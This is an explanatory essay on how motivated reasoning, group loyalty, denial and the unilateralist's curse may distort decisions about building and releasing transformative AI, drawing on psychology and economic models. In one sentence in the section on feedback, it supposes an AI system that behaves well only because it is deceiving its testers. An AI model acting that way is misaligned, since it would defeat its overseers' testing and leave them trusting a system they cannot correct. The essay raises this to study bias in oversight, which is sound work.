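# Motivated reasoning, group loyalty and high stakes in decisions about transformative AI

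## The decisions at issue and the biases suspected of distorting them

Motivated reasoning occurs when people's wishes steer them, usually without their noticing, toward a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. Psychologists have studied it on topics from capital punishment to veganism. There is a smaller literature, going back to the mid-2000s, on whether it also distorts judgements about artificial intelligence (AI). The people who build, release and govern AI have a personal stake in what they conclude about it, through their salaries, friendships, reputations, hopes and fears.

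Transformative AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first term describes an effect and the second an ability, and the two could arrive years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, notes that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, but adds that AI may well spread faster. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

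Executives and researchers at AI companies decide whether to build a more capable system, how fast to build it, and whether to release it. Governments decide whether to speed up or slow down that work. Engineers decide whether to work at these companies, and foundations decide which AI safety research to fund. Companies and governments also decide how to treat their rivals, such as whether to believe a competitor's promise to slow down or to assume that another country will press ahead regardless.

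Disagreement about these choices does not prove bias. As Sarma and colleagues note, two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently because they value different things or tolerate different risks. The suspected bias is that people's wishes and loyalties distort their forecasts.

### One job offer and five biases

Suppose an AI company offers a job to an engineer who trains large AI models. It pays three times her current salary and involves the most interesting problems in her field, but she has read enough to think the company's work might be dangerous. She has to judge how dangerous it is, and whether joining would make things better or worse.

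Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of motive that can affect a judgement like this. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the right answer, whatever it is, while a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular answer. The engineer has both. She wants to know whether the work is dangerous, since she will live with the results like everyone else, and she wants the answer to be no. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the two goals as independent, so a person can want the truth and a particular answer equally strongly. They reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

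Accuracy goals generally improve reasoning. Kunda reports that people who expected to justify their judgements to others considered more alternatives and relied less on first impressions. But the expectation helped only if they had it before they saw the evidence, and it could not correct an error if they knew no better way to reason.

On Kunda's account, people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence to support it. The bias enters through their search for that evidence. The engineer remembers the company's published safety policy and the friend there who takes the risks seriously, but not the researcher who resigned. Everything she recalls is true, and she feels objective because she doesn't notice what she left out.

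This has limits. Kunda and two colleagues led some extraverts to believe that introversion was the more useful trait. These extraverts then rated themselves as less extraverted than those who had heard the opposite, but still as much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. An engineer who had just watched her company's system cause a disaster could probably not convince herself that it was safe.

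Rationalisation comes later, when someone finds reasons for a conclusion or act they have already settled on other grounds. Perhaps the engineer made up her mind because of the money on the evening the offer came, and a week later she tells her friends that the field needs careful people on the inside. That may be a good argument, but it played no part in her decision, and a good counter-argument would not have changed her mind.

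Confirmation bias is seeking, weighing or remembering evidence in favour of what one already believes, whatever the cause. It does not require wanting the belief to be true. An engineer who has thought for ten years that fears about AI are overblown will click on the articles that agree with her, whether or not she stands to gain from it. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by an alignment researcher who earlier studied bias among intelligence analysts, treats motivated reasoning as one of several causes of confirmation bias, along with differing prior beliefs and the habit of discounting sources from the opposing camp. These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. According to Kunda, critics argued in the 1970s that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could equally show people drawing whatever conclusion their earlier beliefs made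 most plausible. Hutmacher and colleagues still count the problem among the field's open questions.

Group loyalty, or tribalism, is the pull to believe what one's group believes and to distrust its rivals. Six months into the job, most of the engineer's friends work at the company, and criticism from a competitor or a campaign group sounds hostile to her before she has weighed it. The same pull could have kept her from taking the job if her old friends regard AI companies as reckless, since she might lose them by accepting. Hutmacher and colleagues think the best predictor of motivated reasoning may be how closely a question touches a person's identity, and that even money and convenience may bias people partly by affecting their identity, though they want more research before saying so firmly.

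Scope neglect is the failure to care more when more is at stake, as when people offer about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The engineer may feel the same vague unease whether the possible harm is a botched product or the death of everyone. If so, the size of the harm doesn't affect her decision, although the salary, which she can picture, still does.

She may still be right to take the job. A bias is a fault in how she reached her answer, and people can reach true conclusions through faulty reasoning.

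### Why long-range questions about AI leave room for bias

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined whose intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had long documented the failures of intuition, while Klein had documented its successes, such as fire commanders who notice that a house is about to collapse. In another study they discuss, neonatal intensive care nurses could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is the recognition of learned patterns, and that it requires an environment with stable regularities, prolonged practice, and quick, unequivocal feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold.

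Long-range questions about AI meet the first condition only in part. The technology has regularities. Sarma and colleagues find real predictive signal in the growth of computing power and in "scaling laws", the fairly steady improvement of models as developers train them with more computation and data. But the decisions also depend on things like how a society would absorb AGI or whether a rival government would keep an agreement. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasting is, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity" environment. They rely on a long study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

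A fire commander has seen many fires, but nobody has had any practice at handling the arrival of AGI, and the usual precedents for transformative AI are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI engineers do get practice at building and testing today's models. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced, and neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill stops. An engineer who is superb at training models is in the same position when asked what AGI would do to civilisation.

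Sarma and colleagues observe that no one can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived. A forecast that humanity will survive is even harder to check, because no one would be alive to see that it was wrong. Even when feedback is available, it can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A developer whose system behaved well only because it was deceiving its testers would get similarly misleading encouragement.

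Experts' record is unimpressive on shorter-range questions, where forecasts can be checked against results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two difficult benchmarks. The forecasters underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by even more. These errors were about capability, however, and someone who underestimates how capable AI will become can still overestimate its danger.

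One well-known piece of evidence against experts' predictions about AI rested on an error. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to MIRI, an AI safety research institute, the two expected poor performance partly because of work on expertise by Kahneman, Klein and others, and they reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their own spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert.

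When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 per cent of the predictions by AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are very sparse, and they cannot show whether the AGI researchers were better informed, were more hopeful, or had chosen their field because they already believed AGI was near.

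Kunda described a limit on motivated reasoning, which is that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows. If so, weak feedback matters because ambiguous evidence allows them to go further. In one study in Kunda's review, people were more likely to see themselves as above average on vague traits than on precise ones, and less likely to do so once the experimenters supplied a specific definition. Terms such as "safe enough" and "under control" in decisions about AI are at least as vague as most character traits.

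Long chains of argument may increase the distortion. The essay on AI risk theory estimates that bias typically has an effect of roughly 10 per cent at each of three steps (choosing evidence, judging it and remembering it) and suggests that these effects multiply. If all three favoured the same conclusion, the combined effect would be about a third. This is a guess about how laboratory results combine, and nobody has measured the combined effect in people thinking about AI.

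Expert opinion on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, varies widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes, for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of this risk. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Bias could produce such a spread, but so could honest disagreement among people with very little evidence.

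### From Yudkowsky's chapter to Critch's list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made an early attempt to apply the psychology of bias to such risks in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, drafted in August 2006 and published in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Most of the chapter applies existing findings about bias to global disasters. Yudkowsky also makes a new claim, that scenarios of human extinction "seem to trigger a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child, on hearing of a threat to everyone, say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people react to the description of an event, and that they associate "the end of the world" with myths and films, unlike a child's cancer diagnosis. The evidence offered for this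 is personal observation, not experiments.

Yudkowsky also did not expect high stakes to improve anyone's thinking. He argued that people make these mistakes because they don't know how to do better, and telling them that human survival depends on the answer doesn't teach them how. The chapter gives an example from his own past, a forecast of a 90 per cent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, he thought the forecast looked like "complete gibberish".

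Andrew Critch's list is narrower and more practical. Critch wrote it in 2018 for a draft research agenda on AI and human survival, but cut it because a prospective co-author worried that AI academics would not know the psychology. The list later appeared in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* (Critch, 2024). Psychologists had found that many famous experiments on bias gave different results when repeated, so Critch chose biases whose evidence had held up and linked each to a particular mistake developers could make.

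Developers might deploy a system without realising that people could no longer stop it. Critch suspects that the illusion of control, which is expecting personal success more than the odds warrant, could lead to this mistake. Developers might also know how powerful the system is but overestimate how well its aims fit with human survival, and here Critch suspects three other biases. Escalation of commitment, better known as the sunk-cost fallacy, would keep a team working on a powerful design that had proved hard to make safe when it ought to switch to another. The mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often, would make a system feel safe to those who had spent months with it. Optimism bias, the belief that bad things are more likely to happen to one's peers than to oneself, would let a team think its rivals' systems dangerous and its own harmless. Critch cites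 good evidence that these biases exist and some evidence that software teams are prone to escalating commitment. It is a conjecture that the biases affect people judging a very powerful AI system.

Critch meant the list to explain why people worry too little. The post concedes that too much worry would be a different problem, because it would deprive people of the technology's benefits, but Critch judged in 2018 that this was not limiting AI development, since researchers had plenty of money and were mostly optimistic. Most of the list could explain too much worry equally well, though optimism bias is harder to reverse. Someone who has spent fifteen years predicting catastrophe and staked a reputation on it also has sunk costs, and a campaigner can overrate how much control a treaty would give. Wishes can also bias people in either direction. The essay on AI risk theory mentions hope for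 a bright future, but also attachment to a theory or a group, and pride in being the sort of person who can face doom. If the engineer had gone to work for an organisation that warns about AI, her pay and her friendships would have depended on the danger being real.

Each side already explains the other in these terms. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people give about AI risk, found six speakers who blamed delay in AI safety on complacency and denial, and one who attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Yudkowsky had warned that people who learn a list of biases can find one in any unwelcome argument, and may then change their minds more slowly than before. He advised looking for factual errors first and leaving psychology out of it if there are none. This helps less with a forecast about the 2040s than with a misread spreadsheet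 column, because nobody can yet point to the forecast's error.

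## Models of why larger stakes might increase self-deception

Yudkowsky and Critch treated biases as defects in thinking. Some economists have instead modelled self-deception as a trade-off, in which a comforting belief makes life more pleasant now but leads to worse decisions later. In these models, people deceive themselves when the comfort matters more to them than the harm from those decisions, though they need not compare the two consciously. One can use such models to work out how higher stakes affect self-deception.

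Whether larger stakes increase self-deception depends on the kind of stake. A person's stake in the outcome is what they gain or lose depending on how the world turns out. Their stake in accuracy is what they gain or lose depending on whether their belief is correct. An airline passenger has an enormous stake in whether the engines work but almost no stake in having the right opinion about them, since she can do nothing about them. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, a survey of this research, argue that the two stakes have opposite effects. People have more reason to deceive themselves when they have already invested a lot in one outcome, and less reason when a mistake would hurt them personally. Voting is the usual example of a low stake in accuracy. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter loses little by holding a mistaken opinion, even when the election matters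 a great deal.

### Workers who decide that a dangerous job is safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of this kind in 1982, in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with something they have done. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, the paper argues that workers take hazardous jobs for the higher pay, then make themselves believe the jobs are safe, and so don't buy the safety equipment on offer.

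Believing the chemical is harmless gives the worker peace of mind but leads him to go without a mask. A deadlier chemical is more frightening to work with, so he gains more from the belief, but going without a mask also becomes more dangerous. If no mask existed and he couldn't afford to quit, the false belief would do him no harm, and he might as well hold it.

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* is also a standard citation for the claim that real workers behave this way. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023), which models people's beliefs as shifting to suit the action they prefer, cites it for the finding that well-educated employees significantly underestimated the risks of the hazardous chemicals they handled. The 2023 paper adds that, similarly, employees' views during the Covid-19 pandemic on whether it was safe to return to work tended to match what they wanted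 to do.

*Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984), however, cites an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers in more dangerous industries did perceive their jobs as more dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers simply decide their jobs are safe. It doesn't rule out a milder version of that idea, since workers could rank the dangers correctly and still underestimate all of them.

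When workers do underestimate danger, habit may be the reason. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville et al., 2005) describes a study of construction workers who underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated the risks of tasks they rarely did. Railway workers who coupled and uncoupled train cars showed a similar pattern. A wish to feel safe would presumably make workers underestimate the risks of rare tasks too. If AI engineers underestimate danger, the mere-exposure effect on Critch's list could likewise be the reason, rather than a wish to feel safe.

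### Bénabou's model of contagious denial

The worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model deceives himself on his own. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked when self-deception would spread through a group.

The model has three stages. First, the members of a group all receive the same news about a joint project, which is either good or bad. Next, each of them decides whether to act, for instance by putting in more work or money, and then waits, feeling hope or dread about the result. Finally the result arrives, and each member receives

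θ × [α × own action + (1 − α) × others' average action]

Acting counts as 1 and not acting as 0. The project's value, θ, is positive if the news was good but may be negative if the news was bad, in which case continuing does damage. α measures how much a member's outcome depends on their own action rather than on everyone else's, and it may be small in a large organisation.

Another number, s, is the weight people put on their feelings while they wait. If s is 0.5, looking forward to a gain of 10 is worth as much as receiving 5, and dreading a loss of 10 is as bad as losing 5.

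When the news is bad, each member can face it or deny it. Those who face it don't act, and they wait knowing what is coming. Those who deny it come to remember the news as good, so they enjoy the wait but act when they shouldn't.

Bénabou deliberately left the usual reasons why people in groups think alike out of his model. Everyone sees the same news, so nobody can learn from a colleague's behaviour, and nobody is rewarded for agreeing. Denial still spreads if the project is harmful (θ is negative), because colleagues who ignore the bad news continue with it and make the future worse for everyone. A member who faces the facts then has more to dread, and so has more reason to ignore them too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

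If the project would still do some good after bad news, the effect in the model reverses, and one member's denial makes the others less likely to deny the truth. For example, football players who refuse to admit that their team is outclassed play harder. This helps their teammates, who can then more easily bear to admit the truth. Bénabou calls this group morale and contrasts it with harmful groupthink, in which denial spreads.

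### A worked example

This example simplifies Bénabou's model. Let θ be 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, let α be 0.4, and let acting cost 1. Nobody discounts the future, denial takes no effort, and people who deny bad news fully believe it was good. Suppose the engineer from the earlier job offer example now belongs to such a group, and the news is bad.

If her colleagues all accept the news, none of them acts, and she gets 0 if she accepts it too. If she denies it, she loses 1 by acting, but anticipating a gain of 10 is worth 10s to her. She later loses 4, because her own action counts for 0.4 of a project worth −10. Her total is 10s − 5, so she does better by denying the news if s is more than 0.5.

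If her colleagues are all in denial, they act whatever she does, and she will lose 6 because of them. If she faces the news, she also dreads that loss, and her total is −6 − 6s. If she denies it, she gives up 1, looks forward to gaining 10 and eventually loses 10, for a total of 10s − 11. Denial is now better for her if 16s is more than 5, so s must be above about 0.31.

She loses 5 through denial in both cases, 1 from acting and 4 from the results of her action. Denial is worth more to her among deniers because it replaces dread with hope, whereas among realists she had nothing to dread. If everyone's s is 0.4, the group can settle into either realism or denial, because each member prefers to match the others.

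The table shows how large s must be for denial to pay when the other numbers change.

| Change to the example | θ if good | θ if bad | α | Among realists | Among deniers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −10 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Both outcomes ten times larger | 100 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Own action matters less | 10 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Only the good outcome larger | 100 | −10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
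| Only the bad outcome larger | 10 | −100 | 0.4 | 4.10 | 0.59 |

Multiplying both outcomes by ten makes little difference, because the pleasure of hoping and the loss both grow tenfold. Only the fixed cost of acting shrinks in comparison. However large θ becomes, the thresholds never fall below 0.4 and 0.25.

Cutting α from 0.4 to 0.1 has a much larger effect. The engineer has as much riding on the project as before but much less riding on her own judgement of it, so she can afford to be wrong. When good and bad outcomes grow together, a small personal share in the outcome matters more than sheer scale. (The row with α at 0.1 is at the edge of what Bénabou's assumptions allow, because the good outcome would only just repay her for acting. With θ at 100 and −100 that problem disappears, and the thresholds are 0.11 and 0.06.)

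In the last two rows, only one outcome grows. A bigger prize makes denial much more tempting, but a worse disaster makes it less tempting here because the engineer's own mistake would do more damage. Bénabou shows that a worse disaster can have the opposite effect among deniers if members' fates depend heavily enough on one another. Worse news can then drive a previously realistic group into denial.

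The assumption that deniers fully believe the good news is strong, because people who know that they tend to explain away bad news will trust their own optimism less. With the numbers in the first row, a group of such people could settle into either realism or denial only if good news had been more than 70 per cent likely to begin with.

### What the model implies for AI, and how well the evidence supports it

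According to Bénabou, collective denial is most likely in enterprises built on new and complex technologies that usually turn out well but carry a small chance of disaster, and whose members can't easily leave, perhaps because their skills and reputations are worth less elsewhere. AI companies fit this description fairly well. An engineer who is one of several thousand would die in an AI catastrophe whether or not she had worked on the system, and her own work might change the odds very little. She therefore gains little from judging the risk accurately, even though her life depends on the outcome. The head of a leading company has more influence and so, on this count, more reason to judge the risk accurately, but may also have more to gain if the company succeeds.

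Bénabou finds that beliefs in organisations tend to pass down from leaders. Suppose that the engineer's payoff depends 0.4 on her own action and 0.6 on her manager's, while the manager's payoff depends only on the manager's own action. With the original values of θ and the cost of acting, the manager denies bad news only if the manager's s is above 1.1, whatever the engineer believes. The engineer has an s of 0.4, so she will face the news or deny it, whichever her manager does. If the manager denies it, she has more to dread, so she comes to share the denial sincerely, not as flattery.

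In a version of the model about financial markets, investors who already hold a lot of an asset have more reason to ignore signs that it is losing value. Bénabou argues that politicians and regulators normally have reason to try to cool a boom, since a crash would damage their careers. But once the boom has gone so far that a crash would be severe whatever they did, they too have a reason to believe that all will be well. A government that had tied its economic plans to AI might be in a similar position.

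People can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. For example, a company that never tests its system for a dangerous ability has no bad result to explain away. Bénabou shows that this avoidance can spread too, when one person's ignorance adds to the risks that others bear.

The evidence that real organisations behave like this comes mostly from finance and from accident inquiries. Bénabou cites a study which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. If they had been profiting from a market they knew would collapse, they would presumably not have bought houses. At the energy company Enron, employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold, although they could have at almost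 any point.

These cases suggest that the optimism was sincere, but they don't show that it spread the way the model describes. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. The examples also come from organisations that failed, and an equally optimistic firm that succeeded would not have faced an inquiry. No one has measured s or α for people who work on AI.

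Bénabou's model is harder to apply to people who warn about AI. They would gain nothing from a catastrophe, so hope for a good outcome should make them underestimate the danger like everyone else. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2009), which presents an earlier version of the model, also covers collective fatalism, in which people resign themselves to a bad outcome. In the 2013 version, Bénabou notes that people who hate disappointment might prefer to expect the worst. *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2008) offers a rival model in which payoffs affect beliefs directly. Optimists think an outcome more likely if it would be good for them, and pessimists think it less likely. A group of pessimists could therefore exaggerate a danger without wanting it to happen. Bénabou's model also leaves out a campaigner's salary and reputation, which depend on what people believe over the next few years.

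### High stakes as a licence for ordinary harms

Large stakes can also distort reasoning by making almost any act look justified. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth a billion units, and that misleading a regulator about a test result does a hundred units of harm. The lie would then be worth telling if it raised the probability of survival by more than one in ten million, because an increase of that size is worth a hundred units.

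Nobody can estimate whether a lie would raise or lower the chance of survival by one in a million. It might help a careful company stay ahead of a reckless one, but it might also weaken the regulator who would have stopped the reckless one. There is no record of similar cases to show which effect is larger. Someone who wants to tell the lie can decide that the overall effect is positive, multiply it by a billion, and conclude that honesty would be irresponsible.

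Scale does matter here. If the outcome were worth only a thousand units, the liar would have to claim that the lie improved the odds by ten percentage points. Colleagues could ask how, and would probably not believe the answer. At a billion units, the improvement the liar needs to claim is too small for anyone to check. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows, since evidence hardly limits claims about one-in-a-million effects. Bénabou and Tirole also cite several experiments in which people used flimsy excuses for being dishonest or harming others, and human survival is at least a more impressive excuse than those.

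A campaigner who exaggerates a study to frighten legislators may make the same calculation, telling herself that a slightly better chance of a treaty outweighs a little dishonesty. The exaggeration may improve that chance, or it may be exposed and discredit the next warning.

People should still take large stakes into account, since ignoring them would be scope neglect. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing the billion-unit loss, the expected loss is ten million units. Halving the risk would reduce that by five million, so a test that uses up one million units is worth running if there is some evidence that it halves the risk, such as a record of catching similar faults. But nobody knows even whether the lie's effect on the large stakes would be good or bad. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a gain and the same chance of producing an equal loss, the two cancel out,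 and only the hundred units of harm remain.

Arguments for racing to build AGI before a rival often rely on the size of the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race and concludes that if countries perceive coming second as infinitely bad, they will rationally remove safeguards to go faster. The model doesn't include self-deception, but its conclusion depends on how bad countries think second place would be, and a government that already wants to race has a motive to think it would be very bad.

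Equally large stakes can support the opposite policy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a self-interested country may prefer a moratorium if the possible harm from a misaligned superintelligence outweighs what the country expects to gain from racing. A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people that pursues aims they did not intend. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that the winner takes all. It argues that AI poses several independent risks of catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, and that some of them could strike long after someone has built AGI. Making the first system safe would remove only one of those risks, so a country could win the race and still suffer a catastrophe. Someone who takes the stakes seriously therefore still has to estimate each of these harms and probabilities, and what they want to be true can affect every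 estimate.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also make reckless decisions without any motivated reasoning. Suppose that ten companies have each learned how to build a certain AI system, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world and study the question honestly, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release would be good. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the system is about 65 per cent.

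Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winning bidder has paid more than everyone else in the auction thought was right. If each of N actors has an independent probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The average of the ten companies' judgements may be excellent, but the decision depends on the most optimistic company.

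Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If one company out of ten releases a dangerous system, an outsider can't conclude that its leaders were greedy or had fooled themselves. They may have been as honest and careful as the leaders of the other nine. But motivated reasoning would make such a release more likely. If the hope of profit raised each company's chance of error from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one released the system would rise from 65 to 89 per cent.

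The number of actors matters too. If each company independently has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistaken release, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three companies and 96 per cent with thirty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the number of independent actors in AI development as large and growing, but its count includes universities, governments and open-source communities as well as the few companies at the frontier. The relevant number is how many actors could take a particular step. Many people could publish a dangerous technique, but only a few companies could train the most advanced system.

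The formula also assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10 per cent however many companies there were, but any mistake would be made by all of them.

The unilateralist's curse can also block good actions. If a treaty to slow AI development needed ten countries to ratify it, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good treaty to be harmful, the treaty would fail about 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

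Bostrom and colleagues propose that when several people could each take a step alone, they should become less willing to do so, for instance by acting only if a majority of them would probably approve. They also raise the objection that this rule might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, since most of the officials with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, goes further, arguing that unilateral action usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars in the past were often too deferential to authority, and that a tendency to act alone may have done some good by offsetting this. They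 think this deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, so the unilateralist's curse may be more dangerous there now than it used to be.

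## Laboratory experiments on reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

Bénabou's model assumes that people can come to remember bad news as good. Most laboratory experiments test a milder claim, that people judge evidence more favourably when they like its conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper set the pattern in 1979 by asking supporters and opponents of capital punishment to rate realistic but invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. The studies differed only in their results, with some finding fewer murders under the death penalty and others finding more. Both groups rated the research higher when its result agreed with their view.

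Other experiments keep the content the same and change who endorses it. Cohen (2003) showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy, and both groups liked it more when they believed their own party supported it.

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments of these types, with more than 18,000 American participants. The correlation between how well information suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it was about 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, this amounts to roughly half a point on a seven-point scale.

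Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. But when Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a psychology website, Democrats and Republicans each thought the average member of the other party was much more biased than the average member of their own.

### Harder scrutiny of unwelcome arguments

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people read arguments they dislike in two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University. The students gave their views on gun control or affirmative action, then rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, taken from campaign groups and political parties. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and said they would later have to explain the controversy to other students.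 Kunda's review suggests that expecting to do this should have made them more careful.

Students with strong views or good political knowledge still generally rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. Those with weak views or little knowledge mostly showed little or no such preference. A computer also secretly timed the students. On average they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that could have been due to chance. Students with strong views or good political knowledge spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25 to 50 per cent. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked the students to write down their thoughts. The students wrote more about the arguments they opposed, and almost all of it was critical.

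The most knowledgeable students also ended up with more extreme views, although they had read the same number of arguments on each side. On affirmative action, their views became about 27 per cent more extreme. Earlier researchers had mostly failed to find this polarisation, and it is probably not the usual result. The essay on AI risk theory describes a related "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief. This effect turned out to be rare, though researchers once thought it was common. It did not appear even on topics fairly similar to the original one, Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

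People can also avoid unwelcome arguments. Taber and Lodge showed students a screen of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it, and let them open eight. Knowledgeable students chose 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from groups on their own side. William Hart and colleagues combined many studies of such choices in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009). The essay on AI risk theory gives their main result as an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of agreeable material, which means that someone choosing between two headlines would pick the agreeable one about two times in three. After years of such choices, a person would know far more arguments for their own view than against it, even if they had judged each one fairly.

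### A threat that improves reasoning

In *Motivated Reasoning and the Wason Selection Task* (2002), Dawson and colleagues found that wanting a particular conclusion can also make people reason better. In the selection task, participants see a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other", and four cards showing a vowel, a consonant, an odd number and an even number. They must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The right answer is the vowel and the even number, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. In a 2017 analysis of 228 experiments, cited in the essay on AI risk theory, only about a quarter of participants chose the even number.

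Dawson and colleagues replaced the letters and numbers with rules about people. Some participants found the rule threatening because, if it was true, they might die early or a negative stereotype about them would be correct. According to the essay, about 50 per cent of these participants looked properly for evidence against the rule, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. The threatened participants were no better at logic, but they looked for a case that would break the rule because they wanted it to be false.

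An engineer who wants her company's AI system to be safe might reason the same way, finding every flaw in a critic's paper without asking what result would prove her own team wrong.

Part of Dawson's result may come from disbelief rather than desire, though. A healthy student who hears that people like her die young has some reason to doubt it, and people presumably look harder for exceptions to rules they doubt.

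### How different starting beliefs can look like bias

Nearly all of this research has the same problem, which is that two people who do Bayesian updating perfectly, and who don't care what the answer is, can still disagree about how good a piece of evidence is. Bayesian updating means revising a probability according to how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than another.

Suppose a company tests a new AI system for safety and the result is "safe". Beforehand, the test was equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound test is right 90 per cent of the time, and a flawed one is right half the time. Before the test, Ana thought the system was 80 per cent likely to be safe, and Ben thought it was 20 per cent likely.

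Ana expected a sound test to report "safe" 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a flawed test to do so 50 per cent of the time. When the test reports "safe", her estimate of the chance that it is sound therefore rises to 60 per cent (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50)). Ben expected a sound test to report "safe" only 26 per cent of the time, so his estimate falls to 34 per cent. If the test had reported danger, Ben would have trusted it more and Ana would have trusted it less. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment showed the same pattern in 1979.

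Cara owns shares in the company. The evidence she has seen so far favours neither answer, but her wish for the system to be safe multiplies the odds of safety by four, so before the test she would say 80 per cent, as Ana does. The report of safety is 70 per cent likely if the system is safe and 30 per cent likely if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3, its Bayes factor. Ana's and Cara's odds both rise from 4 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Without her wish, Cara's would have ended at 7 to 3.

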